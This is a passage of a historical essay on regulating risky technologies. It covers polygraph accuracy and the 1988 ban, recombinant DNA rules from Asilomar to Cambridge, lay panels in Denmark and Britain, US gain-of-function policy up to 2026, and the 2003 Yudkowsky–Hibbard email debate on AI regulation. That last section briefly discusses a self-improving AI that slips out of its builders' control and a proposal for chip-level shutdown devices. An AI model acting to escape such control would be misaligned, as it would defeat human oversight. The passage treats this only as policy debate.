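Some federal funding ended before the report came out. In February 1974 the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, which gave federal grants to state and local police and prisons, said it would no longer pay for psychosurgery, medical research or behaviour modification of this kind because nobody on its staff was qualified to assess or monitor the projects. The Bureau of Prisons closed START the same year, while prisoners were challenging it in court. Ervin's inquiry, the lawsuits and hostile press coverage overlapped, so it is hard to say how much the inquiry contributed to these decisions.

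The Department of Health, Education and Welfare kept funding research on behaviour, but under stricter rules. Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, trace the act mainly to medical scandals such as the Tuskegee study, a long-running study of syphilis in Black men in rural Alabama. The act required local review boards to approve federally funded research on human subjects, and each board had to include at least one member who represented non-scientific concerns. The act also created a national commission, which set out principles of informed consent in 1979.

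The rules applied only to research, so prison officials could avoid review by describing a programme as treatment or discipline. START would probably have avoided review, since the Bureau of Prisons presented it as a way of managing difficult inmates.

### How an examiner infers lying

A polygraph records signs of bodily arousal, which an examiner uses to judge whether someone is lying. Tubes around the chest and abdomen measure breathing, a cuff on the arm measures blood pressure and pulse, and electrodes on the fingers measure sweating. As the Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) explains, no known bodily response is unique to lying, so the examiner has to compare a person's reactions to different questions.

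In a criminal case, the usual method is the control question technique. Suppose someone has taken $750 from an office:

1. In an interview beforehand, the examiner discusses the case, goes over the questions and tries to convince the suspect that the machine will expose any lie.
2. The examiner may ask the suspect to pick a card and then "detect" which one it was. Some private examiners have used marked cards to be sure of getting it right, although federal agencies do not.
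3. With the sensors on, the examiner asks relevant questions such as "Did you take $750 from Jones' office?" They come mixed with control questions about the past, such as "Before age 18, did you ever take anything of value?"
4. The examiner repeats the questions to see whether the pattern holds.
5. A stronger reaction to the relevant questions counts as a sign of deception, and a stronger reaction to the control questions as a sign of honesty.

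In theory, a guilty suspect will worry more about the $750, while an innocent one will worry more about the control question, because almost everyone has taken something and the examiner seems to think it matters. But an innocent person may also be frightened by an accusation that could lose him his job, and the machine records that fear in the same way. The procedure also depends partly on the suspect's faith in it, which is why examiners use the card trick.

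Employers who screened job applicants mostly used a cruder version of the lie detector test. The examiner mixed questions about theft, drugs and past dismissals with neutral ones such as "Is today Tuesday?" and looked for unusual reactions. An honest applicant can easily tell which questions matter and may react to them for that reason alone.

Courts had distrusted the polygraph almost from the beginning. Issues in Science and Technology describes how John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, used his machine in 1921 to investigate a theft from a boarding house where 90 women lived. The press named it the "lie detector". When James Frye confessed to murder and then took back his confession, judges refused to hear a test result in his favour. They held that scientific evidence must rest on methods that scientists generally accept, and the polygraph did not qualify. Employers faced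 no such rule, and by the early 1980s private firms were giving more than a million tests a year for hiring.

### The 1983 review

The federal government wanted to test more of its own staff as well. Its agencies carried out about 7,000 polygraph tests in 1973 and about 23,000 in 1982, almost half of them by the National Security Agency. In March 1983 President Reagan authorised agencies to require tests when investigating leaks and to penalise employees who refused. The Defense Department also proposed to screen people with access to highly classified information. A House committee had already asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, to find out whether the tests worked.

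The office found that nearly all the useful research concerned specific crimes and the control question technique. Estimates of average accuracy in six earlier reviews ranged from 64 to 98 per cent. The office then examined 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards. Ten covered real cases and 14 were simulations, mostly with college students.

| | Real cases: range (average) | Simulations: range (average) |
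|---|---|---|
| Guilty people correctly identified | 70.6–98.6% (86.3%) | 35.4–100% (63.7%) |
| Innocent people correctly cleared | 12.5–94.1% (76%) | 32–91% (57.9%) |
| Innocent people judged deceptive | 0–75% (19.1%) | 2–50.7% (14.1%) |
| Guilty people judged truthful | 0–29.4% (10.2%) | 0–28.7% (10.4%) |

The remaining results were inconclusive, and the office counted these as failures. Researchers who left them out reported higher accuracy. The studies of real cases have better figures in the first two rows, but they often used selected cases, and some had poor evidence of who was guilty. The office concluded that the test did better than chance in criminal investigations, but that its error rates could be significant. It declined to give a single figure for accuracy. It found almost no relevant research on screening.

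Screening can also accuse more honest people than guilty ones when few of those tested are guilty, and better research would not remove this problem. Suppose a company tests 1,000 employees, of whom 10 are thieves, and the test performs as well as it did on average in real criminal cases. It will catch about nine of the thieves (86.3 per cent of 10) and accuse about 189 of the honest staff (19.1 per cent of 990). Of the 198 people who fail, only about one in 22 is a thief.

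The result is so lopsided because honest employees vastly outnumber thieves, and even a small error rate among the honest produces many false accusations. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a more extreme example, with one guilty person among 1,000 employees. A test that was 95 per cent accurate would flag about 50 innocent people along with the guilty one, and a test that was 99 per cent accurate would still flag about ten innocent people.

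In the first example, failing the test raises the chance that an employee is a thief from 1 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. That might justify checking the till receipts again, but it does not come close to justifying dismissal.

Supporters replied that the polygraph was useful whatever its accuracy, because it deterred wrongdoing and people often confessed. The NSA told the office that it cared most about what people disclosed before and after the questioning, but nobody had tested this approach scientifically. The office treated usefulness and validity as separate questions. If the benefit came from confessions, a dummy machine might work equally well as long as people believed in it. The Central Intelligence Agency said it had classified research that supported its tests, but the office did not review it.

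### The ban of 1988

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which Reagan signed in June 1988, stopped most private employers from screening staff and applicants with lie detectors. They may not request a test, use the results of one, or punish anyone for refusing. The law covers voice-stress analysers and similar devices as well as polygraphs. It has several exemptions:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees, and federal agencies may test certain contractors in defence and intelligence.
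- Security firms may give polygraph tests to applicants for some jobs, such as guarding power plants or moving cash.
- Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to them.
- Any employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the missing property and there is reasonable suspicion. The employee may refuse, and the employer needs other evidence before firing anyone.

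The last exemption fits the research fairly well, because it allows the test in the one setting where some evidence supported it. The exemption for government is harder to defend. A missed spy can do far more damage than a missed shoplifter, but that does not make the test better at finding spies, and trained people may be able to beat it. Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007) reports that in October 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs to screen staff and applicants without a specific cause, four years after the National Academy of Sciences questioned the method.

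The act covers only devices, so employers could turn to written honesty tests, which ask applicants about their attitudes to theft. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed these tests in 1990 and found too little evidence to say whether they predicted dishonesty.

### Regulating a mistaken belief

A government can have good reason to regulate a technique because it works or because people wrongly believe it does, but the harm differs. Ervin feared methods that could change a person's values, so he wanted to require consent. Workplace lie detector tests did harm because employers trusted the results too much. Consent did little to protect an honest cashier who agreed to a test because she expected to pass, so Congress had to stop employers from acting on the results.

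Subliminal advertising differs from the other cases because a hidden message that has no effect harms almost nobody. The FCC's argument about deception still holds, and banning a useless technique sacrifices very little. The ban also protects people if somebody finds a version that works. The danger is that lawmakers use up their attention on an imaginary threat rather than on the ordinary, visible advertisements that sold things in 1957.

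The two grounds also call for different evidence. Researchers need controlled experiments to show that a technique manipulates people. To show that people trust it too much, they need its error rates, the share of people tested whom it is meant to catch, and some knowledge of how employers or officials use the results. Companies that sell a technique have little incentive to collect any of this evidence, and most legislators cannot.

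### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress had set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the executive branch or on lobbyists for technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised it. Committees requested studies, staff assembled panels of outside experts and stakeholders, and the finished reports usually set out options without recommending one. The panel for the polygraph study included a union official, the president of a polygraph firm, and leading academics on both sides of the dispute. The office could not license or ban anything. It published about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

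Republicans had won both houses the previous November and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. They argued that the office duplicated work by the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office and the National Academies, and that its studies often arrived after Congress had voted. Some conservatives also thought it leaned left. They especially resented the 1980s reports in which it questioned Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles.

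The office's defenders, including the Republican congressman Amo Houghton, answered that it cost only about $22 million a year and could save far more by steering Congress away from bad projects. They said none of the other bodies did the same job. The National Academies worked mainly through committees of experts and were not part of Congress, while the Research Service mostly produced shorter summaries of existing knowledge.

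The complaint about speed was fair for many of the larger studies, which could take two years. But the polygraph review took nine months and arrived while Congress was still arguing about Reagan's directive. The charge of bias is harder to settle, because a report that finds a president's favourite project unworkable will look partisan to his supporters even if it is right. The bipartisan board was meant to protect the office from that suspicion, but it could not stop a majority that wanted to save money from defunding the office. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

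## Genetic engineering since 1973

The scientists who developed genetic engineering were the first to call for restraint. They did so in 1974, when the technique was about a year old and had hurt nobody, so the public had a rare chance to set rules before an industry depended on it. Disputes since then have mostly been about who should judge the risk and which experiments the rules should cover.

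### The moratorium and Asilomar

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join genetic material from different organisms and put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the material as it multiplies. In 1973 researchers discussed early results at a conference in New Hampshire and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the possible dangers. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biologist, and ten colleagues published an open letter in three leading journals asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. They feared that harmful bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or that harmless ones might pick up genes that cause cancer. Aidinoff and Kaiser point out that the work needed only benchtop equipment, so it could be done in ordinary university buildings in the middle of cities.

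About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the pause. Nearly all were life scientists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. They agreed that researchers should still avoid some experiments, and that the rest could go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated risk.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American biomedical research, turned this into detailed rules. According to testimony by its director, recorded by NIH, an advisory committee went through half a dozen drafts before recommending a text in December 1975. A second committee, which included specialists in law and ethics, reviewed it two months later. The guidelines came out on 23 June 1976. They combined two kinds of protection:

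- Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good habits, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses.
- Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3, and relied on bacteria that would struggle to live outside the laboratory. At EK2, no more than about one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive.

Researchers looked up their type of experiment to find the combination of physical containment and bacterial strain it required. DNA from primates, for example, needed tighter containment than DNA from cold-blooded animals because it was more likely to carry viruses that infect people. Sometimes a laboratory could use weaker bacteria to make up for less secure physical containment.

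The estimates behind these levels were largely guesswork. Maxine Singer, who had co-chaired the 1973 conference and helped to organise Asilomar, stressed in *Testimony/California State Legislature* (1977) that countries were taking precautions although nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism. She told Congress that the guidelines rested on judgement and consensus because so little was known. But the guidelines were easy to correct, as Collingridge would later recommend. When the feared accidents did not happen and tests suggested that the standard laboratory bacteria were fairly safe, NIH relaxed the rules in stages from the end of the 1970s.

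NIH could punish violations of the guidelines by withdrawing grants, which scared universities, but it had no power over companies that did not take its money. Singer's testimony, in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), called for enforceable rules on private work. She also argued that NIH was the wrong body to enforce them, since it was a principal sponsor of the research. The Atomic Energy Commission had shown the problem with such a dual role a few years earlier. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none.

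### What the scientists left out

Critics complained that the people who wanted to do the experiments had decided what counted as a problem. The Asilomar conference dealt almost entirely with accidents and did not take up germ warfare or whether anyone should alter human genes. *Dealing With Experts*, by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, noted in 1977 that General Electric already held three patents in the field and that two universities had applied for others.

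The Federation of American Scientists raised deliberate misuse and the biological weapons treaty in *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976). By then the Soviet Union was bringing genetic engineering into its secret biological weapons programme.

Singer defended the narrow agenda. She said that scientists must not knowingly harm others in their research, so they had to settle the question of safety before continuing. The ethics of future applications deserved a wider debate, she argued, but researchers could take responsibility for applying knowledge only once they had it. Berg later added that the organisers had set weapons and ethics aside because laboratory safety was more urgent.

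This is a reasonable plan for a meeting of a few days, but it is much weaker as a general principle, because with weapons the knowledge itself can be dangerous. Asilomar's organisers also could not ensure that the wider debate took place, and the debate about weapons took another quarter of a century to reach American research rules.

### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA work in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and on 8 June a weekly newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long been at odds with the university, called a public hearing for 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines.

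After a second hearing, on 7 July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research* reported. Less risky work could continue. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by 30 days. It also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose its members. In the City of Cambridge (1976) letter that named them, he explained why he had turned down two other designs. A board of supporters, opponents and neutrals would have split into camps that competed for the neutrals. A board of scientists would have been hard to fill with open-minded people, because the dispute had started among scientists. He therefore picked Cambridge residents from different walks of life:

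- Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, as chair;
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, as vice-chair;
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee;
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, a nun on the staff of a Catholic hospital's board;
- Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University;
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer;
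- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor;
- John Brusch, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases;
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker.

Later accounts list seven or eight members, perhaps because some leave out the commissioner. Cambridge Day notes that none had done biological research. But they were an unusual group of laypeople. Sullivan had handpicked them, and they included a doctor, a nurse, an engineer and two former politicians.

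The board had to decide whether P3 research could harm public health in the city. Sullivan allowed its members to hire consultants, see laboratory plans and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They met twice a week through the autumn and worked rather like a jury. On some evenings scientists explained their experiments, and on others the two sides debated in public. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. Some professors at both universities opposed the research, so the board never had to rely only on experts who supported it.

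The board finished its report on 21 December 1976. It unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. It also argued that scientists alone should not settle how much risk the public must bear. The council adopted the rules on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none, with Vellucci in favour, and took most of the board's proposals directly into City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The main additions to the federal rules were these:

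- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria of at least EK2, so laboratories had less room to trade one kind of containment for the other.
- Each institution had to write a safety manual, train all laboratory staff and test its bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics.
- It had to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in its workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
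- Its safety committee needed at least one outside member, approved by the city's health policy board.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories.
- Nobody could do work that required more than P3 and EK2.

Violators of Cambridge's ordinance faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The most important difference from NIH's guidelines may have been scope. The guidelines covered research depending on who funded it, whereas the ordinance covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, closing a gap that Congress had left.

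Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that it had educated itself very well and judged soberly. Singer said its report should quiet doubts about whether laypeople could handle technical questions. But the board's remit was as narrow as Asilomar's. George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard as a student, later complained that the Cambridge debate had ignored bioterrorism and dealt almost entirely with accidental release.

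Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns held similar reviews. In 1981 Cambridge added rules for large-scale manufacture, including a yearly inspection, before the biotechnology company Biogen moved in. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that Biogen had said it would happily follow NIH's guidelines. The Science History Institute now counts more than 250 biotechnology companies in Cambridge. Aidinoff and Kaiser give the ordinance much of the credit, because it made the rules clear and won public trust. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, so the growth is better evidence that strict local rules did not drive the industry away than that they attracted it. The committee still exists under a slightly different name. According to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Laboratory Biosafety*, it issues permits to laboratories,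 and every new applicant must appear before it.

### Consensus conferences in Denmark

Cambridge had invented its procedure for a single dispute, but Denmark made lay panels a routine part of national politics. In the mid-1980s its parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology. The board advised parliament much as the Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress, but it also had to encourage public debate. In 1987 it held its first consensus conference, on genetic engineering in industry and farming. It borrowed the name from American medical meetings at which panels of doctors agreed on the best treatment, but replaced the doctors with citizens.

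The usual procedure ran as follows:

1. The board advertised for volunteers or wrote to a random sample of residents, then chose about 15 people who varied in age, sex, education and occupation.
2. The panel spent two weekends learning about the subject and writing its own questions.
3. It helped to choose the experts who would answer them.
4. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts answered and the panel cross-examined them.
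5. The panel wrote a report with its conclusions. Experts could correct errors of fact but could not touch the judgements.
6. The board gave the report to parliament and the press.

A Danish panel had more control over its subject than the Cambridge board because it chose its own questions, which could include ethics or corporate power. But its report was only advice, whereas the Cambridge council asked its board for rules and then passed them.

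Parliament sometimes did what a panel wanted. After the 1987 conference, it kept genetic engineering of animals out of a national research programme. After another in 1989, it rejected the irradiation of food, except for dried spices. These cases suggest that the panels had influence, but nobody knows how parliament would have voted without them, and many members may already have agreed. The conferences probably had more influence when a decision was near and the parties had not yet taken sides. Other countries copied the format, often without a parliament that planned to use the results. The Danish government stopped funding the board in 2012, and it continued as an independent foundation.

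### The embryology authority

Britain gave laypeople a permanent place in a body that makes binding decisions. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock how the law should treat human embryos. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority with a lay chair and many lay members, and a ban on keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament adopted both in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990.

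The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) opened the following year. Clinics need its licence to offer in vitro fertilisation, and scientists need one to use human embryos in research. The 1990 act barred doctors, embryo researchers and people who fund such research from being chair or deputy chair. These groups had to make up at least a third but less than half of the other members, which guaranteed some expertise and a lay majority. Ministers appoint the members, who therefore represent the public less directly than a panel drawn by lot would.

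The act also shows how a precise scope test can fail. It described an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but cloning, first achieved with an adult mammal in 1996, makes an embryo without fertilising an egg. In 2001 a campaign group persuaded the High Court that the act therefore did not cover cloned human embryos, and Parliament rushed through a ban on implanting them. Higher courts later reversed the ruling, reasoning that Parliament had meant to protect embryos however they were made.

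The authority's record on public opinion is mixed. In 2003 it asked whether parents should be free to choose a baby's sex for non-medical reasons. More than 80 per cent of respondents said no, and the authority advised keeping the prohibition. A parliamentary committee objected that nobody had shown enough harm to justify a ban, but Parliament wrote the prohibition into law in 2008. The respondents were people who cared enough to reply, so their answers may overstate public opposition.

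The other well-known case led to permission. Some women have faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and a clinic can replace them with a donor's. The child then inherits a little DNA from a third person. The authority held workshops, open meetings and a survey in 2012, found general support once people understood the purpose, and advised the government that it could allow the treatment under careful controls. The House of Commons agreed in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. Scientific reviews and patients' campaigns also influenced that vote, but the consultation gave members of parliament better evidence of informed opinion than a newspaper poll would have. The authority then approved patients case by case, so it could catch mistakes early.

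### Bird flu and the funding pause

Deliberate misuse, which Asilomar had set aside, became a concern again after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel mainly of scientists and security experts that could advise on research but not forbid it.

In 2011 the board reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had each made versions that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In December the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012, as Berg's group had done in 1974, but the experiments in the two papers were already finished.

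Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full, partly because nobody had a workable way of giving the details only to people who needed them. In March the board looked at revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that year. The Dutch government meanwhile made Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper abroad. A court upheld that demand in 2013, but an appeal court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds.

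By the time a paper reaches a journal, many people may already know what it contains, so officials turned to deciding which projects to fund. The rules changed repeatedly over the next 14 years.

| Rule | Research covered | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Policies of 2012 and 2014 | Work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, if it might have one of seven worrying effects | Funding agencies and, later, universities' own committees |
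| Pause of October 2014 | Projects likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air | The White House, with exceptions granted by NIH |
| Framework of December 2017 | Projects likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | A health department panel, if the funding agency referred the project |
| Policy of May 2024 | A much longer list of agents, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens | Researchers and universities first, then the funding agency |
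| Policy of July 2026 | Work that makes any biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways | A funding ban, with independent review of other risky projects |

The 2014 pause followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. Officials called the paused work "gain-of-function" research, meaning research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The phrase is too broad for a rule, because biologists routinely enhance organisms for harmless reasons, such as making vaccines. The government therefore had to specify which organisms and abilities it meant.

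The 2014 and 2017 definitions relied heavily on the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which required officials to predict the result of an experiment that nobody had done. The American libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues that NIH used this discretion to keep funding dangerous work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, during the pause. NIH officials at the time maintained that the experiments did not meet the definition. The two sides still disagree, but the design of the 2017 framework was plainly weak. The health department's panel saw only what the funding agency sent it, so the agency that wanted the research also decided whether anyone else would review it. Reason notes that the panel considered only a handful of projects and let almost all of them proceed.

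The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. The order covered research that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or produced any of seven results, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. It therefore combined tests of harm, intent and capability. Officials had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy but took more than a year. The government withdrew that policy almost as soon as biosafety staff had prepared for it. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) studied how those staff had interpreted it.

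### The ban of 2026

The White House approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy also restricts a second category, "international research of concern". Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists some of the seven outcomes that define the banned work, including undermining vaccines, changing which species an agent can infect and recreating an extinct agent.

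The main change, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), is that a test based on what the research could lead to replaces a limited list of pathogens. The 2012 list of 15 agents, for example, did not include any coronavirus. The new test can cover an unknown virus, but it requires researchers and officials to make more of the predictions they found so difficult after 2014. An over-cautious university may stop harmless work to protect its grants, and an ambitious researcher may see no danger in a promising project.

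Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy expands independent review, which addresses the main weakness of the 2017 framework. The policy also sets up a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet, including research done entirely on computers, but it does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

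In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease specialists warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. The American Society for Microbiology gave a similar warning. Supporters of the ban answer that an accident with an enhanced virus could cause the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent. Neither side can reliably estimate the risk it fears, because serious laboratory accidents are rare and the value of advance warning is hard to measure.

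The government still regulates this research mainly through funding, as it did in 1976. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* says the new reporting rules may also cover some privately funded work, but the ban itself applies to federal support. Because the ban rests on an executive order rather than a statute, a later president could withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

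## The dispute over regulating unfriendly AI, 2001 to 2014

The first genetic engineers had called for restraint themselves, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "friendly AI", wanted the government to stay out of AI development. In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist in Wisconsin, told him this was a fundamental error. They argued by email when nobody was close to building the systems that worried them. The exchange produced a draft law with a compute threshold, controls on chips and inspectors inside AI projects.

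### The position of 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how designers might build a planning system that helps people without harming them. He warned that such a system might quickly improve itself far beyond the human level. He advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain it by force, so its safety would have to come from its own goals.

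His chapter on policy marked regulation and "relinquishment" (giving up the research) with a minus sign, and "selective support" with a plus sign. If anyone tried to get Congress to regulate AI, he expected the final rules to be "completely unworkable". He also thought AI development already tended towards safety, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem of friendliness.

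That argument assumes that the researchers who know how to make a system safe also decide what it is for and when it is ready. Others may make those decisions, as when the Atomic Energy Commission approved the reactor near Detroit despite its own experts' doubts.

### Hibbard's reply

Bill Hibbard worked on software for displaying scientific data at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, dated 9 May 2003, Hibbard (2003) attacked the institute's position by asking who would own the most powerful AIs. He argued that they would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. He expected those organisations to choose the AIs' values, with corporations choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power.

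The good intentions of individual researchers would not prevent this. Researchers would publish their breakthroughs, sell them or do the work for hire, or a government would seize them, and the wealthy organisations would get them. Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement could force these organisations to build AIs that protected everyone's interests. The movement would work through elected government, as earlier movements had done with dangerous cars, household chemicals and pollution. The regulation would need to include an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

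He was especially worried about AIs that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He also complained that the institute's guidelines for designers relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a rich company could interpret them however it liked.

Hibbard was right about who would own powerful AI, since frontier models now come mainly from a few companies with enormous data centres. But his argument also depends on those companies being able to give a powerful AI the values they want, which Yudkowsky thought they could not do.

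### Accident or self-interest

The two men and several others argued for the rest of the month in an email thread called "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis". Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered on 10 May that few people want to destroy the world, and that the real danger was somebody doing it by accident. He said that anyone fighting over which values to give an AI was fighting over who got to commit suicide. A company that tried to build a superintelligent servant would lose control of it instead of ruling everyone else, he argued, because "the AI would not hear what they thought they had said".

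He therefore thought rules could do little. He knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researchers already understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. He saw no chance of forcing friendly AI on a builder who opposed it.

Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them. Hibbard replied the next day.

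| Assumption, according to Yudkowsky | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term"; intelligence includes understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its computers, and everyone has much the same designs | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get hold of the important ones |
| No AI will suddenly improve itself and pull ahead of the rest | He had not assumed this, and his book discussed how AIs would evolve |
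| Giving an AI a morality is easy | He had never said that safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can examine a design and tell whether it is safe | People already expect them to do this for nuclear power |
| Builders and society will want different things from a design, in ways officials can understand | AIs built for profit or for military victory could harm everyone else |

The fifth row matters most, because an agency that cannot tell a safe design from a dangerous one can only ban everything or approve everything. Hibbard's nuclear comparison supports his case less than he thought, because nuclear regulators could rely on well-tested physics and AI had no comparable theory in 2003. Even with that physics, regulators misjudged which kind of accident was most likely before Three Mile Island. But the lack of theory is also a reason not to leave the matter to developers, who had no better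 way of checking their own work.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part, thought the two sides disagreed mainly about how fast AI would advance. In a "hard takeoff", one system improves itself so quickly that nobody has time to react. In a "soft takeoff", AI advances gradually, which leaves time for peer review and regulation. Yudkowsky worried about a hard takeoff. In a message of 26 May, Hibbard predicted that the first truly intelligent machines were probably decades away, and that years or decades more would pass before the singularity. He accepted that regulation would come too late if everything happened quickly.

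Hibbard thought a government could prohibit AI, leave it unregulated, or regulate it. He considered prohibition technically impossible and politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits. He also thought that leaving AI unregulated would almost certainly end badly, and that the public would not tolerate it once machines became surprisingly clever. So he chose regulation as the best of several bad choices.

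He also addressed the objection that rules would slow honest projects and let outlaws win. He replied that outlaws would have to hide large computers, skilled staff and network connections, while cooperating projects would have the resources of corporations and governments. He was less confident about countries that refused to regulate. He called this a "disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies would develop AI first because they were richer.

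In 2003, Hibbard thought regulation would be counterproductive while nobody was close to real machine intelligence. He expected neither the need for it nor the political will to become serious until machines showed real intelligence. His position assumed that the public could still take control in the later stage of the Collingridge dilemma, after the technology had become valuable and its owners had the most money to spend on resisting.

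### The draft rule

Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable," that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said that none had yet succeeded. Hibbard took up the challenge in a message of 29 May, admitting that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would need to refine his ideas.

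The rule itself took one sentence. Any machine that learned, and that could perform at least N mathematical operations a second, must have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value". In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour and repeats whatever earns a reward, and Hibbard wanted human happiness to be the only reward it started with. He defined the main terms as follows:

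- A machine learns if its responses to inputs change over time.
- A separate program measures human happiness from faces, voices and body language, after experts in human behaviour have trained it on examples.
- N should be low enough to catch intelligence well above the human level, but high enough to leave ordinary computing alone. Hibbard guessed 10^15, or a million billion.
- Harmless learning systems above N could get exemptions case by case, with inspections to check how their owners used them. Courts would settle disputes.

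He proposed two ways to enforce it. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above N. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with several competing designs and enough money to lure talented people away from illegal work. Under the looser version, private projects could also get licences, but government inspectors would join their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. In both versions, the national academies of science and engineering would oversee a review of every design.

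To find illegal projects, officials would watch chips and people. Few companies could make chips, though anyone could buy them, so Hibbard suggested building a device into every chip faster than N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000. The device would detect when somebody was using the chip in a large cluster on a single problem, and would shut it down unless the owner had an inspection certificate. The government could also end open sales of such chips and allow them only in inspected data centres. Police would recruit informers, since it would be hard to attempt such an ambitious project without many people knowing about it, and some of them would fall out with each other.

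Treaties would forbid the military use of learning machines above N, and an international body like the IAEA would coordinate inspections. Hibbard reasoned that the regulation would not have to be permanent, because safe AIs would take over the problem after the singularity.

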